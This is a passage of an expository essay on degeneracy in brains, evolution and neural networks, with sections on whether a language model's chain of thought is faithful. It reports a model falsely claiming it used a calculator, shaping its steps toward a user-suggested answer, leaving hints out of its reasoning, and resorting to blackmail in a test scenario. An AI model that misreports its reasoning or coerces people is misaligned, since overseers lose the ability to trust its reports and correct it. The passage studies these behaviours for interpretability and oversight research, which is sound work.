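The third entry is only half complete. It also shows that sufficiency is a matter of degree, since AH's route was enough for short words but not long ones. When the team tried a version of the task with longer words and invented ones, she made too many mistakes for them to interpret the scans.

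The two anatomical routes also don't correspond neatly to the whole-word and letter-sound methods. Seghier and colleagues think the temporal sulcus connects a word's meaning to its sound, but AH could read many invented words and three quarters of the irregular ones. An earlier study of healthy readers was also hard to interpret. In *Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks*, Seghier, Lee and colleagues (2008) scanned 43 people reading the same regular words aloud. They found two networks whose activity varied independently from person to person, plus visual, motor and auditory areas that everyone used. One network included areas previously linked to irregular words, and the other included areas linked to invented ones.

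The team then timed 15 of the readers on both kinds of word. They expected people who read irregular words relatively quickly to rely more on the network linked to irregular words, but found the opposite. They suggest that greater activity may reflect greater effort, so a reader's most active network could be the least efficient one. If so, the most active area in a scan is a poor guide to which route produced the answer.

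### Four ways to remember moving dots

Patients with the right lesion are rare, so researchers also look for alternative routes in the differences between healthy people. In *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, Noppeney, Penny and colleagues pointed out that group studies treat these differences as noise around one common system. If people instead use different systems, their scans should fall into separate clusters. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a study of reading aloud that found four such clusters among people who performed equally well. All the readers used one area for recognising words and another for speaking, but they differed in the frontal areas they used between these two steps.

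Jansen, Salami and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple brain activation patterns underlying successful visual short-term memory*, applied the idea to 113 adults aged 23 to 87. Each person saw three sets of coloured dots, remembered the direction of up to three of them, and after eight seconds set a pointer to one of those directions. The team compared brain activity when people held three directions in memory with activity when they held one. They grouped brain areas into seven modules, removed each person's overall level of activity, and used a clustering method to sort people by the remaining pattern of activity.

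Four groups emerged, with 35, 24, 42 and 12 members. One used visual areas the most and frontal control areas the least, and two others did roughly the reverse. The average number of directions people remembered ranged from 2.35 to 2.49 across the groups, and neither this number nor the precision of their memory differed significantly.

The groups appeared to perform equally well, but they were so small that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The number of groups is also uncertain, since two statistical criteria favoured four and a third favoured seven. Jansen and colleagues suggest that some people pictured the dots while others described the movement to themselves in words, but they did not ask participants which strategy they had used. To test this explanation, they would need to instruct people to use one strategy or the other and see whether the scans changed to match.

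The relation between frontal activity and performance may still differ between the groups. In two groups, people with less frontal activity remembered directions more precisely, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.41. The correlation was 0.12 in a third group and −0.15 across everyone. An analysis of only the whole sample would have missed this pattern, although neither of the stronger correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

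### What damage adds to the picture

The most serious problem with evidence from patients is that raised brain activity after a stroke need not be compensation. Price and Crinion reviewed studies of people who had lost speech after damage to the left hemisphere. The matching area on the right often became more active, but this happened within weeks, before speech had recovered, and the amount of extra activity did not track how well the patient eventually spoke. They concluded that the left side probably inhibits the matching area on the right, and that the stroke removes this inhibition. Disrupting the right-hand area with a brief magnetic pulse can distinguish the two explanations, because speech gets worse if the area was helping and improves if it was interfering.

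The same review describes a more convincing case. Among nine patients with damage to the left temporal lobe, those with more activity in a right temporal area understood speech better. Healthy people showed the same relationship when they listened to distorted speech. The area was therefore a normal part of the speech system that becomes useful when listening is difficult, and the researchers could detect its role without a lesion by making the task harder.

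Brain damage also changes undamaged regions. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* cites the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's observation that an injured brain shows the direct effects of the injury mixed with the whole organism's reaction to it, and that the two are hard to separate. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* notes that strokes generally spare the temporal poles and the front of the frontal lobes, so researchers have to study those regions in people with degenerative diseases, which progress slowly and give the brain time to adjust.

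Partial damage adds a complication. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, 2021) used a computer simulation of hearing a word and repeating it, with a preferred system and a less practised alternative. When the researchers completely disconnected the preferred system, the alternative took over. When they partly damaged both, the long-term effect was much worse, because the level that selects between the systems could no longer determine which would work better. The simulation covered only one task, but it suggests that a small lesion may not do less harm than a large one.

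### Two-digit addition in Claude

Most of these obstacles disappear with a language model, because an experimenter can choose any lesion and test the same model before and after it. To apply Price and Friston's procedure, the experimenter would record which components are active when the model answers questions, ablate some of them, record again on the questions the model still gets right, and trace what produced those answers. The experimenter would also have to account for self-repair, because later components may change their output in response to the lesion without forming a separate route.

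Two-digit addition, which Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the best case to try it on. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features, which are learned units that each tend to respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. They then graphed which active features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows the two pathways already described, a rough estimate of about 92 and a last-digit calculation. In the last-digit calculation, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 favours totals ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the two pathways give 95, the total ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Because totals ending in 5 are 10 apart, the method still works if the rough estimate is off by up to 4.

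Neither pathway can produce 95 alone, so in Price and Friston's terms they are two parts of one sufficient set. Blocking the last-digit pathway should make the model give answers of about the right size that often end in the wrong digit. Blocking the rough estimate should produce answers that end in 5 but could be far too large or too small, since 18 possible totals of two two-digit numbers end in 5. If the model still answered 95 after either lesion, it would have another route that the graph does not contain.

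Lindsey and colleagues supply part of a biologist's list:

| Entry | What the study supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | One route, made of two pathways that work in parallel | Any second route, such as carrying the one |
| When the model uses each | The last-digit feature also responds outside plain sums, for example when the model works out the year of a journal volume | Whether the model uses the same route for longer numbers, or when it writes out its working |
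| When one is blocked | Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 pushes answers towards totals that end in 8 | Accuracy over many sums with a whole pathway blocked |
| What they share | Both pathways start from the same two numbers and meet in features for the final total | Which of these parts every route would need |

The gap in the first row comes partly from the method. The graphs normally include only features that are active on the prompt, so they would not show a latent route. They also take as given which words each attention head attends to, so they would not show a route that relied on attending to different words.

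The same study uncovered a latent pathway. When someone asks Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features that are active by default. A graph of the answer "basketball" would leave out the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with a similar one about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. The model apologised instead of naming a sport. Changing the question exposed this default reaction without a lesion, much as distorted speech exposed the role of the right temporal area in healthy listeners. When the researchers then weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty. This lesion supported the idea that those features normally hold the default reaction back.

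When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one. This method is correct, and the model may well be able to follow it when it writes out each step. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying, so the model described a possible route, not the one that Lindsey and colleagues traced. People can also reach the same sum in different ways without any sign of it in their answers. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites a study in which native Chinese speakers and native English speakers did simple arithmetic with the same numerals and performed equally well, but showed markedly different brain activity.

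### How many routes a chain of thought should name

Unlike the model's explanation of its sum, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, which makes its faithfulness harder to judge. If Claude writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" and then answers 95, the final step can copy the digits from the written working, and the two internal pathways can also compute 95 directly from the question. If both happen, the written working describes only one of the two routes to the answer.

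On one view, a chain of thought is faithful if the route it describes is real and was enough to produce the answer. No explanation of a computation with billions of numbers can include everything, and a reader who checks the working learns something true about why the model answered 95. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defends a similar position, arguing that researchers often treat a chain as unfaithful when it is only incomplete, because writing compresses a computation spread over many components into a single line of text.

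On this view, a route that could have worked doesn't count unless the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues give three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as it said in its written reasoning. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none and seems to have guessed. When the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. In the second and third cases, the model described routes it hadn't used, so its written reasoning fails on any view.

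Others want a chain of thought to report every route that influenced the answer, mainly for oversight, since a person reading the reasoning to catch bad behaviour is most interested in the influence the model left out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A chain that omits the hint may still contain reasoning that would support the answer. Under the one-route view, such a chain could be acceptable, even though the model would have answered differently without the hint.

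It is hard to decide which routes must be reported. Price and Crinion's stroke patients had areas that were active without helping them to speak, and a language model has many components whose contributions cancel out or are tiny. Requiring only the routes that made a difference doesn't solve the problem. If two routes each lead to 95, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so by that test neither made a difference and the chain need not mention either.

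A third position is that no one can say whether a chain is faithful without stating the conditions. Paclet and Duprat's point that degeneracy is relative to an output and a disturbance applies to faithfulness too. For example, one could claim that changing the digits Claude writes while adding two-digit numbers changes its answer when the question stays the same. Experiments could show that this claim is true and that a similar claim about three-digit sums is false. For the hint experiments, the relevant condition is the removal of the hint, and under that condition the chain is misleading even if its arithmetic is sound.

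Whoever chooses the conditions in this approach can choose ones that make the chain look good. To prevent this, the conditions should be based on how the chain will be used. Someone checking a sum needs to know whether the written steps were enough, while someone monitoring a model for hidden motives needs to know what the model does when the stated reason is removed and what it does when an unstated one is. With that safeguard, the conditional view seems the most defensible of the three, since it explains why the other two lead to opposite conclusions about the hints.

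### Editing, cutting and resampling written steps

Written steps are easier to lesion than neurons because an experimenter can edit the text. In the addition example, they could change the written 9 to an 8 and let the model continue. If the model answered 85, that would show that the final step copies from the text. If it answered 95, either the final step can get the total some other way or the model noticed the error and corrected it.

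Changes like this have the same weakness as zero ablation, since they put the model in a state it might never reach by itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared inserting text with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations from a given point and the researchers select those with the property they want to study. In the decisions they examined, inserted text had small and unstable effects by comparison. A null result from an edited chain is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores what it writes.

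Resampling can also measure how much a single sentence matters. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence, set aside those in which the model wrote a similar sentence again, and checked how often the final answers changed. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than those that carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19. The model can notice the zero, or it can convert the number to 419,430 and count from there. A sentence proposing the conversion made the model much more likely to reach the right answer.

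This is close to what a biologist would want for the second entry in the list. A hundred continuations show how often the model takes each written route and how often that route leads to the right answer. Seghier and colleagues similarly compared how strongly different readers used two pathways. The list would still cover only one model and one question.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence and measured how much this changed its predictions for each later sentence. This maps which written steps depend on which, and it can reveal steps that more than one line of reasoning uses. If two lines both depend on the sentence that restates the problem, an error there would damage both. Blocking attention to a sentence does not necessarily remove its information, though, because a sentence in between may already have repeated it.

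Repetition is also a familiar problem for deletion. When Macar and colleagues removed a step, the model often wrote the same idea again a few sentences later, so the lesion seemed to have no effect. They therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer came back. Plans were hard to remove this way, but removing them changed the outcome a great deal. This fills the third entry, what happens when a route is blocked, better than a single deletion could. The team also found that, in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, sentences about the model's own survival had little effect on whether it did so, although a reader would naturally have taken them for the motive.

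All these experiments concern routes that pass through the text. They can't identify a route that the model never writes down, such as the two pathways that add 36 and 59. To find those, an experimenter would have to lesion the text and the components in the same study:

| | Internal addition pathways intact | Internal addition pathways ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Written working present | 95 | 95 if the text alone is enough |
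| Written working removed | 95, as Lindsey and colleagues observed | Wrong, unless there is a third route |

If the answer survived each lesion alone and failed only when both were made, the model would have two routes to it. The experimenter could then find out which route prevails when they disagree by changing the written digits while leaving the internal pathways intact. The ablation would have to apply only at the point where the model gives its answer, because the model may need its feature for 6 and 9 to write "6 + 9 = 15". If it does, that feature belongs in the list's last entry, among the parts that both routes share.

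## How development and training keep an outcome while its mechanism changes

Lesions can show that a language model has two routes to an answer, but not how it developed both. Similarly, in biology, two species can inherit an organ from a common ancestor yet build it with different genes, because the genes kept changing after the lineages separated while the organ stayed the same. A network's weights also keep changing during training, often long after it has learned to give the right answers.

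### Developmental system drift

*Developmental system drift and flexibility in evolutionary trajectories* (True and Haag, 2001) named this process "drift" because chance, not selection, decides the details of how the system changes. Some of the evidence came from hybrids. The fruit flies *Drosophila melanogaster* and *Drosophila simulans* have the same pattern of bristles on the thorax, but their hybrid offspring often lack many of these bristles. Hybrids between *D. simulans* and a closer relative keep them.

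Each species accumulates gene variants that work well together but have never been combined with the other species' variants. The longer two species have been apart, the more untested combinations their hybrids contain. A hybrid can therefore reveal a difference between the parents that is not visible in either one.

How often this happens depends on how strictly one counts. In *Understanding developmental system drift*, McColgan and DiFrisco (2024) describe an experiment that silenced 1,333 matching genes in two closely related worm species. The effects differed for 679 genes, but only 91 of these were strong candidates for a real difference in gene function. In another comparison they cite, more than 20 per cent of the genes essential in humans were not essential in mice.

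An organ that keeps its shape during evolution may change internally as much as one whose shape changes. *Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* tracked gene activity in the growing molars of mice and hamsters. The lower molar has changed much less in evolution than the upper one, yet the timing and level of activity had diverged for 21.4 per cent of genes in the lower molar and 17.5 per cent in the upper.

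### Gap genes in two flies

Drift is easiest to follow in a network whose parts biologists already know. In a young fly embryo, four "gap" genes (*hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*) become active in broad bands along the body, and later genes use these bands to lay out the segments. The mother supplies the starting signals in the egg. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* (Wotton, Jiménez-Guri and colleagues, 2015) compares the fruit fly with the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*. The two lineages separated about 180 million years ago, and their mothers supply different signals. The messenger RNA of *bicoid*, which activates gap genes, reaches about twice as far towards the tail in the scuttle fly. Scuttle fly mothers also do not supply the messenger RNA of *caudal*, another activator.

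The team stained 367 scuttle fly embryos to show where the four genes were active and sorted them by age, in steps of about seven minutes at the most important stage. They measured where the edges of each band lay and compared them with existing fruit fly measurements. All figures in the table are percentages of the embryo's length, and positions are measured from the head end.

| Measurement | Scuttle fly | Fruit fly |
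|---|---|---|
| Back edge of the front *hunchback* band when it forms | 56 | 50 |
| Distance that this edge then moves forwards | 8 | none |
| Back edge of the rear *giant* band, early and late | 86, then 71 | 82, then 73 |
| Width of the central *Krüppel* band, early and late | 23, then 14 | 12, then 10 |

The scuttle fly's bands generally start further back and then move forwards faster. By the time the embryo begins to fold, both species have the same bands in the same order and at similar places, although the *Krüppel* band is still wider in the scuttle fly. Calling the final pattern conserved means treating differences of this size as unimportant, which is reasonable here because both flies go on to form normal segments.

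The bands move because neighbouring gap genes repress one another, so the team silenced each gene in turn with RNA interference, a technique that destroys a gene's messenger RNA. Without *Krüppel*, the front *hunchback* band spread backwards in 21 of 41 scuttle fly embryos, but the same loss has little or no effect on the band's back edge in fruit flies. Silencing *knirps* moved that edge in 30 of 54 scuttle fly embryos, while fruit fly mutants without *knirps* show no such change. The same genes repress one another in both species, but some of the repression is stronger in the scuttle fly. Wotton and colleagues call this quantitative system drift.

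But the two sets of results come from different methods. Most of the fruit fly evidence comes from mutants, while the scuttle fly evidence comes from RNA interference, which silences a gene only partly and works better in some embryos than in others. Incomplete silencing could explain why the repression of *knirps* by *hunchback* looked weaker in the scuttle fly. It can't easily explain the effects that looked stronger there, although the fruit fly mutants might have compensated for their missing genes as the zebrafish mutants did. A separate experiment supports the idea that the mother's signals cause the early difference. When the team bred fruit fly embryos without the mother's *caudal*, the rear bands formed in time but ended up too far back, much like those of the scuttle fly at the same age.

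### The vulva of two worms

Drift has changed the signal that triggers vulva formation in nematode worms. In both *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, the same three cells form the vulva, with the middle cell taking one fate and its neighbours another. In *C. elegans*, a cell in the gonad triggers this with a growth factor called EGF, while in *P. pacificus* the trigger is a different family of signals, called Wnt. The two worms' last common ancestor lived 250 to 420 million years ago.

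*Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk* (Wang and Sommer, 2011) gives counts for *P. pacificus* worms with different genes missing. The genes *egl-20* and *mom-2* code for Wnt signals, *lin-18* codes for a receptor that detects them, and *bar-1* codes for a protein that relays the signal inside the cell.

| Gene missing | Worms | Normal number of vulva cells | Average number of cells induced |
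|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 3.0 |
| *bar-1* | 118 | 0% | 0.0 |
| *egl-20* | 50 | 100% | 3.0 |
| *mom-2* | 56 | 83% | 2.4 |
| *lin-18* | 43 | 93% | 2.7 |
| *mom-2* and *lin-18* | 62 | 2% | 1.3 |
| *mom-2*, *lin-18* and *egl-20* | 52 | 0% | 0.7 |

We can calculate the geneticists' interaction score here by replacing growth with the share of the three cells that are induced. The single mutants have shares of 0.8 and 0.9, so the double mutant would have 0.72 if the effects were independent. It has 0.43, which gives a score of −0.29. Losing *egl-20* as well halves the remaining share, though losing it alone has no effect. The Wnt signals therefore back one another up within *P. pacificus*.

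Wnt mutants of *C. elegans* don't fail in this way. In that species, Wnt signals act earlier to keep the cells able to respond, and later to set the orientation of one of the three cells. The pathway has also changed in *P. pacificus*, where the Wnt receptor LIN-17 captures some of the signal and so restrains vulva formation. True and Haag point out that both worms lack a vulva without the gene *lin-39*, but the cells that would have formed it fuse with the skin in *C. elegans* and die in *P. pacificus*. An experimenter who recorded only whether a vulva formed would conclude that the gene does the same thing in both.

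### Explaining the conserved process

An explanation of vulva formation that names EGF holds for only one of the two worm species. A broader explanation holds for both: the gonad sends a signal, and three particular cells respond by forming the vulva. When the gonad was removed from ten *P. pacificus* worms early in life, none had any induced cells, which confirms that the signal is needed. Biologists commonly explain drifting systems at this broader level and treat the specific genes involved as a detail that varies between species.

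Biologists comparing species have to show which level the species share rather than assume it. McColgan and DiFrisco illustrate this with the backbone, which vertebrate embryos build from blocks of tissue that form one after another. Genes that switch on and off in a regular cycle set the timing. Researchers identified 40 to 100 such genes in each of the mouse, the chicken and the zebrafish, but only the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5* cycled in all three. The blocks, the process that forms them and the broad signalling pathways are conserved, but most of the cycling genes are not. In insects, by contrast, the identities of many segments are conserved while the process differs. Some insects form their segments one after another and others form them all at once, so an explanation based on one shared segmentation process would be wrong.

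Philosophers call a related problem multiple realisation, in which different physical systems realise the same kind of state or process. It became important in arguments against theories that identified every kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that a critic of such a theory needs only one mental state that two creatures share but realise differently. If an octopus feels pain, for instance, it does so with a brain very unlike ours. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) note that people have concluded from this that mental processes are not brain processes, and that psychology and other sciences have their own explanations, independent of the physical details.

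Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have already developed a biological concept of multiple realisation, called degeneracy, as an alternative to assigning each structure one function. The argument matters because some philosophers had used neuroscience to deny that multiple realisation happens in living creatures.

Polger and Shapiro, who are among the sceptics, don't accept every difference as evidence. In *Bird Brains* (2017), they require that one classification groups the two things together and another separates them. The features that separate them must also be among those that put them in the same group, and the difference must go beyond ordinary variation within that group. A red watch and a blue watch fail this test because colour has nothing to do with telling the time, while a spring-driven watch and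 a quartz watch pass.

The worms also seem to pass, since EGF and Wnt are different signals and each makes the cells form a vulva. The flies are a weaker case because their gap genes are the same and repress one another in the same pattern, so one could describe the two networks as a single mechanism with different settings. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* argues in reply to Polger and Shapiro that biological cases are not scarce, even by their criterion.

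The criterion is also useful for circuits in language models, where a difference in connections counts only if it affects how each circuit arrives at the answer. Two circuits with largely different connections, like Chen and colleagues' subgraphs, would still fail the test if those connections carried the same information in the same way.

### Does natural selection favour overlap?

Comparing species shows that mechanisms change, but not why animals have overlapping parts. Edelman and Gally argue that natural selection both requires degeneracy and produces it. Selection requires degeneracy because a species can adapt only if its members survive most mutations and still vary. If every job depended on a single part, most mutations would do harm. Exact copies would protect against mutations but add little variation, whereas parts that overlap only partly can cover for one another and still differ.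 Selection produces degeneracy because it acts on whole animals, and a part that helps with several jobs does an animal no harm.

James Whitacre and Axel Bender tested the first half of this argument with a simulation in *Degeneracy*. An artificial organism has 16 proteins and eight traits. Each protein can contribute to two traits and has 10 units of work to divide between them, and each trait has four proteins that can contribute to it. The environment demands an amount $E_j$ of trait $j$, the proteins supply $T_j$, and fitness falls with the total shortfall:

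$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \max(0,\ E_j - T_j)$$

In the redundant version of Whitacre and Bender's model, proteins come in groups whose members all serve the same two traits. In the degenerate version, two proteins may share one trait and differ in the other. When a mutation disables a protein, the remaining proteins redistribute their work to reduce the shortfall. Whitacre and Bender examined which combinations of deletions keep fitness within 5 per cent of its original value, and how many different sets of trait values one further mutation can produce from those combinations.

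| Result | Redundant | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| Single mutations tolerated, early in the search | 30% | 38% |
| Combinations of deletions tolerated | about 280 | about 660 |
| Different sets of trait values one mutation further on | about 90 | about 1,900 |

The degenerate organisms tolerated more damage because a spare protein at one trait could help make up for a loss at another, even when it couldn't serve that trait itself. Suppose trait 1 loses a protein while trait 3 has one to spare. If a protein working on trait 2 can also serve trait 1, it can move there, and the spare protein from trait 3 can take its place if it can also serve trait 2. In the redundant organisms, a spare protein that serves only traits 3 and 4 can't help trait 1, even indirectly.

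The number of tolerated combinations did not explain the difference in the last row. Adding proteins made both the redundant and the degenerate versions more robust, but the redundant version still reached few new sets of trait values, while the degenerate version reached many more.

Whitacre and Bender call the number in the last row evolvability, but their simulation doesn't show that any of the changes are beneficial. The organism starts with exactly the traits that its environment requires, and the only mutations are deletions, so all 1,900 new sets of trait values are worse in that environment. Some might be an advantage elsewhere, but the simulation doesn't test this. It also doesn't show that real species have degenerate parts because such parts made their ancestors more adaptable. In his later opinion paper, also called *Degeneracy*, Whitacre lists degeneracy's total contribution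 to biological robustness as unknown.

### Overlap without an advantage

Overlap could also accumulate by accident. Suppose protein A does a job alone, and protein B happens to stick to it with no effect. A mutation then weakens A so much that it can work only when B is attached. Since B is already attached, the mutation is harmless and may spread by chance, leaving the animals that carry it dependent on both proteins. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed this kind of explanation in 1999 under the name constructive neutral evolution. The process tends not to reverse, because further random mutations are more likely to damage A than to restore its independence.

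Similarly, after a gene with two jobs is duplicated, one copy may lose the first job and the other copy the second. The organism then needs both copies but functions no better than its ancestor did. Researchers can test such histories by rebuilding ancestral proteins and checking whether the simpler version worked as well, as they have done for a proton pump in fungi. Many biologists assume such changes were neutral unless there is evidence that they gave an advantage.

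These two stories explain parts that need each other better than they explain backups, which random mutations should eventually destroy. Whitacre and Bender suggest how a backup could survive even if selection didn't favour it at first. A new gene whose function partly overlaps with those of several others compensates for the loss of any one of them. Eventually a mutation disables one of the others, which makes the new gene necessary, and selection then keeps it. A gene with one exact copy is much less likely to be protected in this way, because only a mutation in that copy would make it necessary.

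Drift can also remove interactions between genes that look permanent. Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026), in *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, simulated the evolution of the gene network that maintains a plant's stem cells. Some interactions became essential and stayed so for thousands of generations. Even these disappeared over a long period in which selection only preserved the existing pattern, and changes elsewhere in the network compensated. A part shared by every present-day version of a network may therefore still be replaceable, given enough time and the right order of changes.

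### Drift within a training run, convergence between runs

Training has no population or offspring, so the comparison with evolution needs some care. McColgan and DiFrisco restrict developmental drift to traits that species inherited from a common ancestor. It is unsurprising if traits that evolved separately depend on different genes. Saved copies of one model from different stages of training resemble an ancestor and its descendants, and models fine-tuned from the same base model resemble sister species. Two networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between their solutions is convergence.

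In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads that did a particular job could change during training, with some dropping out and others taking over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The size of the circuits also fluctuated. This pattern within each model closely resembles developmental drift, but the similarity across model sizes is convergence, since each model trained from its own starting weights. The models are small by current standards, and the tasks were simple ones, such as completing the sentence about John and Mary.

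Separately trained networks do not always converge. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, and found two main algorithms. Both place each number at an angle on a circle. The one they called the Clock multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

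The other, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out the sum from the midpoint's direction. The distance of the midpoint from the centre is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right)\right|$$

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 4 is close to the rim, at 0.97 of the radius. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, so the Pizza method fails there while the Clock method still gives 8. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. The two algorithms can therefore be equally accurate, but a Pizza network is less confident when its two inputs lie nearly opposite each other. This is degeneracy in the biological sense, and the condition that distinguishes the two mechanisms is known. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it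 learned, and some networks contained both.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues separately trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including keeping track of a position while moving, to measure how much their solutions vary. They compared the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, patterns of activity over time, and weights. Harder tasks made the activity patterns more alike but the weights less alike. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures. A single degeneracy score would have hidden the opposite effects of task difficulty on activity and weights.

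### What makes a circuit unique

Within a single network, size seems to have the opposite effect. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on Boolean tasks under many settings and counted the subgraphs that did each task equally well. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more of these subgraphs. Training methods that push a network to use few connections were only weakly related to whether it had just one.

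These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who compare whole networks, whereas this study counts subgraphs within each network. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons that all carry the same signal, and any one of them is enough. Every non-empty subset of these neurons is then a working circuit, so there are $2^n - 1$ circuits, which is seven for three neurons and 63 for six. Doubling the width from three to six multiplies the number of circuits by nine without adding a new mechanism, and two networks of this kind would still look very much alike.

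The study found a similar pattern for task difficulty. When the researchers simplified the task, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits within it grew. Counting circuits can therefore make a network appear to have many mechanisms when it has only one.

Even a tiny network can have many complete explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained one on exclusive-or, which has only four possible inputs, and found 85 perfectly accurate subgraphs. Each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

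### Three accounts of overlap in language models

One explanation for overlapping parts in language models is that training favours them, as dropout can. Suppose two heads must together add 1 to the right answer's score, and the loss is the squared distance of their total from 1. If one head does everything and dropout independently disables each head a tenth of the time, the average loss is 0.1. If each head supplies half, the loss is 0.25 when one is disabled and 1 when both are, so the average is 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.055, nearly half as much. However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

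Training might also keep two overlapping heads because each handles cases that the other misses. This explanation is the closest equivalent to Edelman and Gally's account. If it is right, one head should fail on some inputs where the other succeeds, which researchers can check. Four of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small behaved differently from the name movers, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that these differences lowered the loss and so led training to keep the heads.

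The neutral alternative starts from the shape of the loss. Without dropout, let the two heads supply pushes a and b. The loss is

$$L = (a + b - 1)^2$$

The loss is zero wherever a + b = 1, so all solutions on this line are equally good. Only the two points where a or b is zero use a single head. The rest use both, so we should expect some overlap unless something pushes training towards one of those two points. The line also contains solutions such as a = 1.4 and b = −0.4, in which one head opposes the other, much like Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights.

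The point on the line that training reaches can depend on chance differences in the starting weights. Suppose each push is the product of two weights, one for reading the stream and one for writing to it, and the two weights start out equal. Each training step then multiplies a and b by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If the heads start at 0.03 and 0.01, they finish at 0.75 and 0.25. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, doesn't favour either head. The penalty on a push of size a is at least 2a, so the minimum total is 2 for every positive split of the work. The minimum for the opposing solution is higher, at 3.6.

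Real models have far more weights and perform many tasks at once, so this example shows only that overlap needs no special cause. It fits Chen and colleagues' proof that very different subgraphs can reach nearly the same total, and the finding that wider networks contain more equivalent circuits. In their work on the loss landscape, Bushnaq and colleagues also treat weight settings with equal loss as a normal feature of trained networks.

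The remaining explanation is that some of the overlap exists only in the results of the search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of a "minimal" circuit and shows that they differ, using a toy network whose five parts are combined by exclusive-or. A network of the same type shows how much the minimal circuit depends on the definition. Its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output equals $x_2$. Part $v_1$ carries $x_2$, parts $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$, and parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both carry $x_1 \oplus x_2$.

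| Circuit | Why it counts as minimal |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | No circuit with fewer parts gives the right output |
| $v_2$ and $v_4$ | Removing either part, or both, changes the output |
| $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ | Removing any one part changes the output, though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together doesn't |

Eight of the 32 possible selections of parts give the right output. A search that starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time would stop immediately, because every single removal spoils the result. It would return all five parts as necessary, even though $v_1$ alone is enough. Investigators using other definitions might report only $v_1$, or $v_2$ and $v_4$, and all three answers would be correct under their own definitions.

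This account explains much of the variety in the circuits that searches find. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of copying, repeated searches on one model produced different circuits with a shared core. Chen and colleagues found that stricter requirements increased the overlap. The account doesn't explain the backup name movers, which researchers found by ablating heads in the whole model rather than by searching for a subgraph.

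Much of the variety among circuits therefore probably comes from the search, and the neutral account is the best default for parts that really do overlap. Nobody seems to have made the comparison on language models that would be needed to show that training favours overlap. Researchers could train several copies of a small model from the same starting weights, disabling random heads in only some of them, and measure self-repair throughout. They could then stop disabling heads and continue training. If the extra overlap shrinks, the pressure from disabling heads was maintaining it. If it stays, overlap can persist without being favoured, and finding it in a finished model would be weak evidence of what produced it.

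### When the shared explanation is enough

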